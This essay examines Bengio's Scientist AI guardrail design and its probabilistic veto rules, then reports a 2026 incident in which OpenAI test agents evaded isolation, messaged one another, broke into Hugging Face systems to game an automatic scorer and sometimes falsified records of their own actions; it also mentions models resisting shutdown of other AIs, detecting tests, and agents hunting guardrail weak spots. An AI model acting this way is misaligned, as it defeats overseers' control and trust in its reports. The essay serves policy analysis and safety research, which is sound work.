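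In September 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the misbehaviour of AI agents to the way companies train them. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of human writing and picks up patterns that reflect the writers' goals, such as staying alive. Developers then use reinforcement learning, adjusting the model by trial and error so that behaviour they score highly becomes more likely. If raters score a chatbot on how much they like its answers, it learns to flatter them. If developers score an agent on finishing tasks, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, as Russell described, and a similar reason to gain control of its surroundings.

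Bengio uses words like "seek" to mean that a system behaves as if it were pursuing what its training rewarded, whether or not it has any inner experience.

Bengio thinks imitation is much of the problem. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to stop people from shutting down other AI systems. It is hard to see what reward a model would gain from that, but protecting one's own kind is very human. In his September post, he also explains cooperation between agents by their overlapping goals, without imitation, which weakens this argument a little. LawZero doesn't have to settle the question, since its design avoids both kinds of training.

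AI companies try to train the bad behaviour away. Bengio calls this a game of cat and mouse that the companies may lose, because the most advanced models can often detect tests and behave better during them. He concedes that nobody can show that the companies' approach will fail.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and 12 colleagues, proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. It would help human scientists, act as a guardrail on other AI systems, and eventually help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. In a later overview, LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and plans to increase the first while restricting the other two.

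Scientist AI would take a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and give the probability that it is true, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next word. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train it. Developers could start with the same text that companies use now, but they would label nearly all of it as things people said, with the source and date. They would label as fact only direct measurements, the output of computer programs, and proofs. If the Flat Earth Society says on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the system learns only that the society said so.

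The system then has to explain why the society said it. When it explains a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true, even if the data never show this conclusively. The best explanation of the web page is that a group of people hold a false belief, because a flat Earth would contradict too much other evidence. Patriquin's description of the model as built on demonstrably true and false statements is misleading, because verified facts would be a small part of its data and most of its work would be judging claims that nobody has verified.

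Suppose a company announces that its new drug is safe, and the system initially assigns a 50% probability to that. The company would probably say so either way, perhaps with 95% probability if the drug is safe and 90% if it isn't, so the announcement raises the probability of safety only to about 51%. If an independent laboratory that is right nine times out of ten also finds the drug safe, the probability rises to about 90%. A model trained to imitate people might repeat the company's claim, especially if many websites had copied it.

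The ideal answer to any question is what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. It weighs every theory of the world by how plausible it was at the start, with simpler theories favored, and how well it explains the data. No computer could calculate this exactly for all of human knowledge, so a neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate it. Another component, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor gives each a probability, and people can inspect the resulting chain of reasoning.

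The training must also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded the system for being right, it would learn to make forecasts that come true because people act on them. LawZero would train each version on a fixed set of past data and never choose between versions based on what happened after their release. The data for a later version could include the bank's failure, but only as another event to explain.

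### From a probability to a veto

A guardrail doesn't need goals, because it only has to predict whether an action will cause harm. But it needs a rule for turning uncertain predictions into a decision, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out some cautious ones.

Suppose an AI agent wants to install an update on a hospital's servers, and three theories about the update fit the evidence so far:

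| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Weight × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The update works as described | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| It has a minor fault | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| It can erase patients' records | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

Adding the last column gives an average chance of harm of 0.0332. If the hospital's limit is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the update, despite a one-in-twenty chance that it can erase patients' records.

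One of the 2024 rules selects the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, then uses only that theory's chance of harm to decide whether to allow the action. Here that is the record-erasing theory, with a product of 0.03. The chance of harm under that theory is 0.6, far above 0.05, so the guardrail blocks the update.

Bengio and his co-authors proved that, with enough data, this rule does not underestimate the true chance of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. It doesn't establish how much data is enough. The assumption about the source rarely holds for an agent, whose actions change what it observes next.

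They proposed another rule for a changing world. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose weight is at least a chosen fraction of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail refuses the action if any kept theory puts the chance of harm over the limit. The record-erasing theory has 0.05 of a total weight of 1, so the rule keeps it only if the fraction is 0.05 or less. If the fraction is 0.1, the rule drops that theory. The highest chance of harm under the remaining theories is then 0.01, so the guardrail allows the update.

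The rule's guarantee holds only if the fraction is very small. If the true theory began with a weight of 0.1 and the hospital wants to be 95% sure of not underestimating the harm, the fraction must be below 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. A theory with about half a per cent of the weight could then block an action. In practice, the true theory of a complicated system would start with far less weight than 0.1, so the guardrail would have to let even less plausible theories block an action.

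Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns. The player learned which levers paid best, but to imitate a conflict between profit and safety, an unusually large payout made the machine explode and ended the game. The most cautious guardrails blocked almost every move, so there were few explosions and little reward. With less cautious settings, the rule for a changing world performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows that caution can prevent harm, but not that these rules balance safety and reward better than averaging does.

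It also illustrates how limiting the risk of each action can still leave the total risk very high. If every move carries a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 moves is about 93%.

### The 2026 safety case

The guardrail in the 2026 paper goes back to using the average chance of harm, but compares it with the chance of harm if the system does nothing. Suppose the hospital faces a 0.001 chance of harm if it skips the update. Installing it raises the chance to 0.0332, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 34. The guardrail would block the update if its threshold were a tenfold rise in the odds, but not if it were a hundredfold rise. This rule is simpler than searching for an alarming theory, but how well it prevents harm depends heavily on the threshold and on the quality of the Predictor's estimates.

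The paper is mainly about whether training could accidentally produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the odds of a specified harm, such as the system copying itself to outside servers, beyond a limit its designers set. To cause such harm, the Predictor would usually have to give many falsely reassuring answers that are consistent with one another. The team argues that few possible Predictors would do this and that training gives them no advantage, because it never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause.

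According to the central theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is no more than C × R. To define these two numbers, the team groups possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks' settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a million.

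The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that R and C are small is harder. The team argues that they are, but has not established this for any particular harm. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

As an example, the team imagines a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. The team calls these figures illustrative and doesn't assume independence in the theorem. But the example makes the danger look much smaller than it may be, because a neural network's mistakes often have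 a common cause. A Predictor that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason alone.

The wider argument also depends on several things that nobody has yet demonstrated:

- Developers can build a program that reliably separates claims from facts across a vast body of text. The paper gives requirements for one but no finished method.
- With enough computing, the Predictor comes close to the ideal answers.
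- Statements of fact keep their intended meaning in subjects like politics or psychology, where nearly all the data are things people said.
- Nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions.
- A guardrail using the ideal answers would keep the total risk acceptable over a long period, as well as for each action.

Even if all of this holds, the theorem covers only harm from goals that arise inside the Predictor. It doesn't cover harm from human misuse, errors caused by too little data, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that developers build on top of a Predictor.

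LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper on 2 July, admits most of these limits and calls the result "not an absolute guarantee". Its claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" is too strong. The paper gives reasons to expect the two to go together in this design, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

### What LawZero has tested

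In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a Scientist AI prototype. It described an experiment on existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

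One of the disturbances resembles a technique developers use in training, so models might learn to recognise when they are being trained. That supports Bengio's worry that models can behave well only when they are being trained or tested, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, describes two kinds of test that LawZero plans. It would train small Scientist AI models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Retraining is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees, because the model has already learned to imitate people.

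The 2026 paper suggests more specific checks. Researchers could ask the model about a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and see whether it distinguishes the two. They could also reword or translate a question to see whether the model's probability changes when it shouldn't. These tests would cost little compared with training a leading model and would show fairly quickly whether the central idea works on a small scale.

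### Whether a predictor could still acquire goals

Long before LawZero existed, researchers worried about AI that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that such a system, known as an oracle, can still affect the world through its answers. A skilled one might persuade people to give it more control. Among other remedies, the paper proposes letting the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that are probably safe.

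That remedy assumes the oracle already has the goal of escaping. Bengio hopes to train an oracle that never has goals, which would be far more useful because it could answer any question. But people would have to trust that the training worked, whereas they can check a short list of answers.

A network might also develop goals that its training never rewarded. Bengio and his colleagues reply that such a network would have to lie to pursue them, and that its lies would be errors, which training penalises. The Explainer's written reasoning should also expose some schemes. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words, a problem they have only partly solved. Their reply is weaker against a plan that needs only a few well-placed lies than against one that needs many.

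Another objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask how likely each of 1,000 possible actions is to achieve a goal, then have a program carry out the one most likely to succeed. Bengio now intends to do something similar. He told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized non-agentic AI in his presentations, and that after the guardrail he wanted to build an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees.

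This answers the complaint that customers want agents, but it takes the project beyond the mathematics it has published. Bengio said in April that similar proofs would work for an agent. The paper that followed left agents to future work, so for now the case for the system customers want most depends largely on his assurance.

### Errors where they matter most

The Predictor could be right almost all the time and still fail as a guardrail. According to the paper's accuracy argument, enough computing power makes confident mistakes rare among the questions the system usually receives. But a capable agent that wants approval for a harmful action may look for unusual questions that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety rules.

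Bengio accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail's position is hopeless in a "completely adversarial case" because no neural network is perfect. But he said the system would estimate how far to trust its own answers and refuse an action when it was unsure. He also said that if LawZero trained both the agent and the guardrail, it could stop the agent from learning to exploit the guardrail's weak points.

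His point about training both doesn't help LawZero's first planned product, which would monitor agents that other companies had trained. Those agents might learn from the guardrail's past refusals. The guardrail's uncertainty estimate would help only if it detected that a question was unusual, and it could be wrong about that too.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI a more realistic role, as one part of a larger system that also includes independent checks and operational controls. The hospital could first run the update on a copy of its servers and keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. A wrong prediction would then be less likely to lead to the loss of patient records.

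The best argument for the guardrail may be that it would differ from the systems it monitors. Wiblin remarked that Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself, which makes little sense if the company doesn't fully trust Mythos. Bengio agreed that a monitor built differently would be less likely to side with the agent. This advantage doesn't depend on the theorem holding. But the monitor would have learned from much the same text, so it could still share some of the agent's blind spots.

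### Companies and the calendar

Bengio argues that AI companies could adopt his method while keeping their network designs, computing systems and raw data. They would change only how they label the data and what they train the network to do. He thinks a system that learns causes might also reason better than current models in unfamiliar situations.

Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing heavily in a method that gave them better models. Bengio replied that they hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were too focused on competing to try a different method. The mathematics has been public since the summer, so that part of his explanation no longer applies. Companies still have good reason to wait, since the paper argues that Scientist AI can in principle match an ordinary model's predictive power but doesn't test this.

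Cost may be a bigger obstacle for the guardrail. Bengio agreed that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the cost of computing. He expects a guardrail to need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But he warned that an agent can find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. If so, a cheaper guardrail will be least reliable against the most intelligent agents, which most need monitoring.

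Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might gamble on Scientist AI. Bengio called the idea plausible but put more hope in a group of countries. He argued that middle powers such as Canada and Britain could compete with the leading laboratories by specialising in safety. The money Canada and Germany have promised LawZero is a first step, but it is far less than the billions that Wiblin says a full-scale model would need.

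Time is the hardest problem. Bengio expected the engineering to take much of the next year or two, while companies were already trying to have AI systems design their successors. He considers this the most dangerous use of a system they can't trust, because the system might plant hidden flaws in a more powerful successor. If the companies succeed before LawZero has a reliable monitor, it will come too late for the decisions where it would be most useful.

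Bengio's answer is to release something at every stage. A rough guardrail might not meet the conditions of the proofs, but he thinks it could still reduce the risk and give researchers more time. He also said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, and that relying on a single approach would be foolish. Those are good reasons to fund Scientist AI alongside other research, but they don't make it more likely to work or to arrive in time.

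LawZero could probably produce a useful experimental guardrail within a couple of years. It is much less likely to produce a Scientist AI agent that competes with the leading models in that time, unless a large company or several governments pay for it. LawZero is a small laboratory that won its main funding only in September, so the lack of a prototype result in November is not damning. But a small comparison doesn't require a billion-dollar computer, and if LawZero hasn't published one by the end of 2027, the delay will be harder to excuse.

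### What a result would change

In January Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, and in April he attributed it mostly to his mathematical work. Experimental results would give other people a reason to share his optimism.

If a small Scientist AI model matched an ordinary one in ability and was clearly more honest, LawZero would have the demonstration Bengio founded it to provide. Engineers could test the method themselves, which would give LawZero a kind of influence that the Report and the UN Panel cannot have.

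If LawZero clearly failed, with an honest model that was much less capable, companies could cite its work as evidence that making AI safe greatly reduces its capability, and Canada and Germany might hesitate to pay the rest of the money. A mixed result is more likely, such as a retrained open model that catches more harmful actions than existing monitors but has no mathematical guarantee. LawZero would then be one of several groups making useful safety tools, but companies would not have much reason to change how they train their most powerful models.

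Even if LawZero's technical work succeeded completely, LawZero would still depend on governments, because a company or a state could remove the guardrail. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

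## The case that events and other people did more

While LawZero was still working on its guardrail, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Within ten weeks of OpenAI admitting this, the heads of the leading laboratories had called for slower development, and their companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. The pause letter that Bengio signed in 2023 had led to nothing comparable. Perhaps events like this breach, and the many people who worked on AI safety before Bengio or alongside him, have done more for it than he has.

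People who credit events and other people for what happened in 2026 mostly leave Bengio out rather than argue against him. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presented the White House accord as a reaction to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet" and did not mention Bengio. David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI, credited Trump. OpenAI and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, both called the breach a "warning shot".

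### The people beside him

AI safety already had a few hundred full-time staff and its own donors before Bengio joined it. The Report is a review, so it also depends on other people's research. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how fast agents' tasks were getting longer, and the 2026 edition cites those measurements. Apollo Research, a similar group in London, ran the tests of OpenAI's o1 that the 2025 edition used as evidence of scheming.

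METR had also gathered evidence from inside the companies before the breach. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information, according to The Decoder. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published three months earlier, had relied mainly on laboratory experiments for evidence of such behaviour.

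On 21 July the British government's AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it had tested cheated at least some of the time, according to The Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*. The institute runs the Report's secretariat but does its own testing.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They exchanged messages, then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

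Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion a day later and admitted its involvement on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published theirs the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

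Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI and METR disagree slightly about the motive. OpenAI thinks one of the main causes was agents looking online for solutions, whereas METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test by cheating, which is the same fault as promising refunds to raise a satisfaction score. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only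 on a small scale.

A company safety team can find a problem and still fail to get anyone to fix it. OpenAI had chances to prevent the breach but missed or failed to act on several signs, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). One of its teams saw the agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

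The independent review also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could redact anything that was not public. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another breach. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they think such agents are often unreliable. They also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and acknowledged that this affected some drafting decisions. But they stood by their conclusions, and OpenAI had not paid them, although it gave them free use of its models.

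OpenAI's public products may be less dangerous than the models in its tests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, CyberScoop reported. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that OpenAI's agents had been involved in another incident in May, and that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

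Official investigators have been slower. In August, 15 American state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry in September. The European Union's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), although lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act reaches. None of these inquiries had reached a widely reported conclusion by early December, so the UN Panel's September brief is the nearest thing to an official verdict.

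### The employees' letter and the September calls

On 28 July employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This request was more modest than the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and it came from people inside the companies.

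The letter appeared 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and a week after OpenAI admitted its part. Its organisers had probably started before the news broke, because a week is a short time to agree a text and collect more than a thousand signatures from rival companies. The letter was also about automated AI development rather than agents escaping from tests. The breach may still have helped the organisers find signatories.

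Company heads took longer. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

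This was more than seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, so the breach alone does not explain the timing. Platformer reported that concern about the attack "roared back to life" after METR's report. Investigators had to explain how bad the attack was, and Coxon's resignation probably added to the pressure.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start".

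The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it had few dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives the main ones:

- **31 December 2026:** Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces how it will introduce internal controls.
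- **31 January 2027:** Minimum standards for those controls are in place. An independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to have met to review whether the company is complying.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which closely describes what happened at Hugging Face. But the companies had not slowed down much by the time they signed. OpenAI had delayed some large training runs after the breach, yet on the day of the signing it introduced products designed to make AI more independent. These events quickly led the companies to make promises, but little compels them to keep those promises.

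### What would have happened without Bengio

If Bengio had continued his earlier research in 2023 and never chaired the Report or founded LawZero, the breach would almost certainly still have happened, because it resulted from how OpenAI trained and tested its models. It would probably have become public too. According to CNAS, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the review, points out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents they contain. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish as much as it did, but METR already had a working relationship with the company, and nothing in either account suggests that Bengio's organizations arranged the review.

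Bengio relied on the investigators for evidence. In his September post about the misbehaving agents, he linked to OpenAI's and METR's accounts for the facts. When he told the Security Council that the behaviour was well documented, he added that independent experts had validated it.

He published that post on 11 September, the day before Amodei's call, but there is no evidence that it influenced Amodei. Altman and Amodei had also publicly accepted the danger since 2023, when they signed the same statement on extinction as Bengio. The new factors in 2026 were a serious incident, a detailed investigation of it and open dissent among their own staff. The calls to slow down would probably have come without Bengio.

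The accord very probably would have happened without Bengio too. Trump's administration had declined to back the Report in February, so the Report is unlikely to have led to a White House agreement seven months later. Bengio had asked senators for independent audits in 2023, but auditing is such a common form of regulation that the accord's resemblance to his request is weak evidence of his influence.

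The breach, too, explains only part of what Washington did. Newsday reported that on 2 June, before the breach, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government checks for national security risks in the most advanced models, for up to a month before their release. The administration was therefore already becoming more interested in testing because of national security, and the breach gave it a reason to ask for more.

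Of the main responses, only the Security Council meeting clearly used one of Bengio's institutions, because he addressed it as co-chair of the UN Panel. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened it as the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France might well have held the meeting without him, but the other three invited speakers all ran AI companies. Agents from two of those companies had broken into other people's systems, and the third company was one of the victims.

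As co-chair of the Panel, Bengio could contradict the companies in front of ambassadors. He said the race between them was "not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose. The Panel was not his idea, and another scientist could have done the same as co-chair. But without the Panel, there might have been no independent scientist present.

The view that events and other people did more than Bengio is largely right about the responses of 2026. It is weaker for earlier years, when the statement on extinction, which Bengio signed along with many others, probably helped turn Sunak's attention to safety. Some of those other people, such as the British institute's testers, may therefore have received public money partly because of that statement.

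The record is not enough to determine how much Bengio influenced people indirectly. According to Kapko (2026), *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. The 2023 letters may have made it easier for a Republican senator to talk about existential risk, or the breach may have been enough. Officials who read the Report may have understood the breach faster, even if they never cited the Report. Some of the employees who signed the July letter may have taken up safety because a founder of their field had changed his mind. To find out, someone would have to ask them, and ask the drafters of the letter and the accord what they had read.

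## The objection that too much rests on one scientist

Bengio kept warning people about AI after he began to build institutions. In the autumn of 2026, he campaigned at least as hard as he had in 2023, while also leading two scientific assessments and a laboratory. Critics can object that these roles conflict, and that institutions so closely tied to one man may not outlast him.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

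On 15 September Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like the controls on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). The interview appeared the next day, as Canada and Germany announced funding for LawZero. A week later he asked the Security Council for licences and compulsory insurance.

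On 8 October Bengio published the open letter in which he admitted to motivated reasoning. He wrote it to persuade employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, chiefly the information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes clashed with the goal of shipping the next model. He rejected each company's claim that it must build self-improving AI before China or a less scrupulous rival does, because he thought no country or company was ready to build such a system safely. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time.

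The advice could backfire, because a company whose most worried employees have left may have nobody watching for warning signs. But OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and the breach of Hugging Face still happened, and Jacob Coxon's public resignation in September probably put more pressure on the companies than another internal warning would have. Leaving probably does the most good when the person speaks out, and the least when someone less careful quietly takes over the job.

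Five days after his letter, Bengio joined Hinton and more than 400 other signatories in calling for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI models. Developers would report every containment failure to the body, and the reports would eventually become public, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). That autumn, he put four proposals to Congress in an Economist article with Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and called for mandatory audits by auditors the companies do not choose. The White House accord is weaker on audits because each company hires its own auditors.

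In November he repeated this message in Berlin. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* quotes him saying "we are all guinea pigs" in an experiment run by about a dozen people. He complained that AI companies still do much of their own safety evaluation, whereas drug and aircraft makers must satisfy independent assessors.

### Brokers and advocates

During these months Bengio held four roles that called for different kinds of behaviour:

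- chair of the Report, which makes no policy recommendations;
- co-chair of the UN Panel, which may not prescribe policy;
- co-president of LawZero, which depends on public money and may sell a guardrail;
- campaigner for licences, audits and insurance.

He also held a Canadian research chair, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's page on him.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, distinguished two roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An "issue advocate" uses expertise to argue for one course of action, which narrows the choices. An "honest broker" widens or clarifies the choices and leaves the decision to others. If a minister asked what to do about dangerous AI models, an advocate might argue for licences. A broker would compare licences with liability, voluntary testing and doing nothing, and explain what each would probably achieve.

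Pielke thought both roles were legitimate. He objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as if the science required it. He also thought that a varied group of experts usually makes a better honest broker than any one person.

As a campaigner, Bengio is plainly and openly an issue advocate. The Report is harder to classify. It describes risks and technical safeguards but does little to compare policies, so it is closer to another of Pielke's roles, the "science arbiter", who answers factual questions for decision-makers. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair at the UN, described a slightly broader role for the Panel, close to Pielke's honest broker, when she told reporters on 1 July that it gives governments "the evidence and the options".

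### Whether the roles conflict

The case against combining the roles has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments with opposing policies can accept the Report and the Panel because neither argues for a policy.
2. Bengio has great influence over what both of them publish.
3. He wants particular policies, and his laboratory could gain from some of them.
4. What people want affects how they judge evidence, often without their noticing.
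5. Governments therefore have less reason to trust the two assessments than if someone else led them.

Bengio accepts the premise about governments. At the July briefing he said that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and pollute the evidence, according to the United Nations' computer-generated transcript. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. But the same distortion can presumably happen within one person as well as within an organisation.

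A reporter at the briefing asked whether a panel that only describes a problem can do any good, since the climate panel had spent years explaining the science without achieving enough. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the UN because scientists' voices matter. In effect, he separates his scientific role from his policy role by keeping them to different settings.

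He did not quite manage it that day. He called himself "agnostic" about how soon AI might begin to design its own successors, but said it was his role "to raise a warning". He told a questioner that developers could build AI focused on "honest answers and factuality", though this might not be the most profitable way. That approach fairly describes LawZero's design, although he did not name LawZero. Asked how to fill gaps in the evidence, he pointed to more investment in universities and "other independent organizations", which include his own laboratory.

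None of this was improper, and a scientist with no laboratory to fund might have given the same answers, but a listener can't tell whether Bengio's need for funding influenced his. His wider campaign raises the same problem. If governments made developers prove their systems safe, demand for guardrails would probably rise. In the October letter, Bengio also mentioned a plan to raise "billions more" for LawZero, and told the employees he was urging to quit that it and groups like it lacked "people like you". He signed the letter calling for an international body to track containment failures soon after the AI minister of Canada, which is one of LawZero's two main funders, had suggested a similar idea.

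Bengio has the final say over the Report, so the claim that he controls what the assessments publish is true there, but it is much weaker for the Panel. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the Panel's 40 members ranked seven working groups by preference and chose where they could contribute most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions in weekly meetings that were open to everyone.

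Ressa said that agreement on this scale pushes the text "toward the center", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the floor of the Panel's concern rather than its ceiling. This process makes exaggeration difficult, but it is a weaker check on the choice of subjects, which a persuasive co-chair can influence without overruling anyone.

By his own account, Bengio played down the danger of AI for years because he loved his work. A sceptic could fairly ask whether his judgement might now be biased in the other direction, since his reputation and his laboratory both depend on the danger being real.

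Still, if Bengio's views had biased the Report, the bias should show most clearly in its passages on loss of control. Those passages are far more cautious than his speeches, and the 2026 edition still called the risk's likelihood ambiguous. As co-chair of the Panel, he also chose his words more carefully than he did with AFP, saying in a United Nations statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His combination of roles therefore seems to harm the assessments' appearance of impartiality more than their content. That appearance matters because these bodies depend mainly on trust, and a government that dislikes a finding can use the chair's campaigning as an excuse to ignore it.

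Disclosure helps only a little. The negotiators who created the Panel required members to declare conflicts of interest, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, and Bengio's positions are already public. But the two governments promised LawZero money seven months after he joined the Panel, so a declaration is useful only if he keeps it up to date.

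Ressa is a better safeguard on some subjects than on others. She knows far more than Bengio about disinformation and press freedom, and can insist that they get space. She is less able to challenge him on whether AI agents will resist being switched off, so other computer scientists on the Panel have to do that. She is also an advocate, and at one point in the July briefing she told reporters she was not speaking as the Panel's chair. The rules do not require the co-chairs to come from different fields, only that one come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

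### The authority he lends

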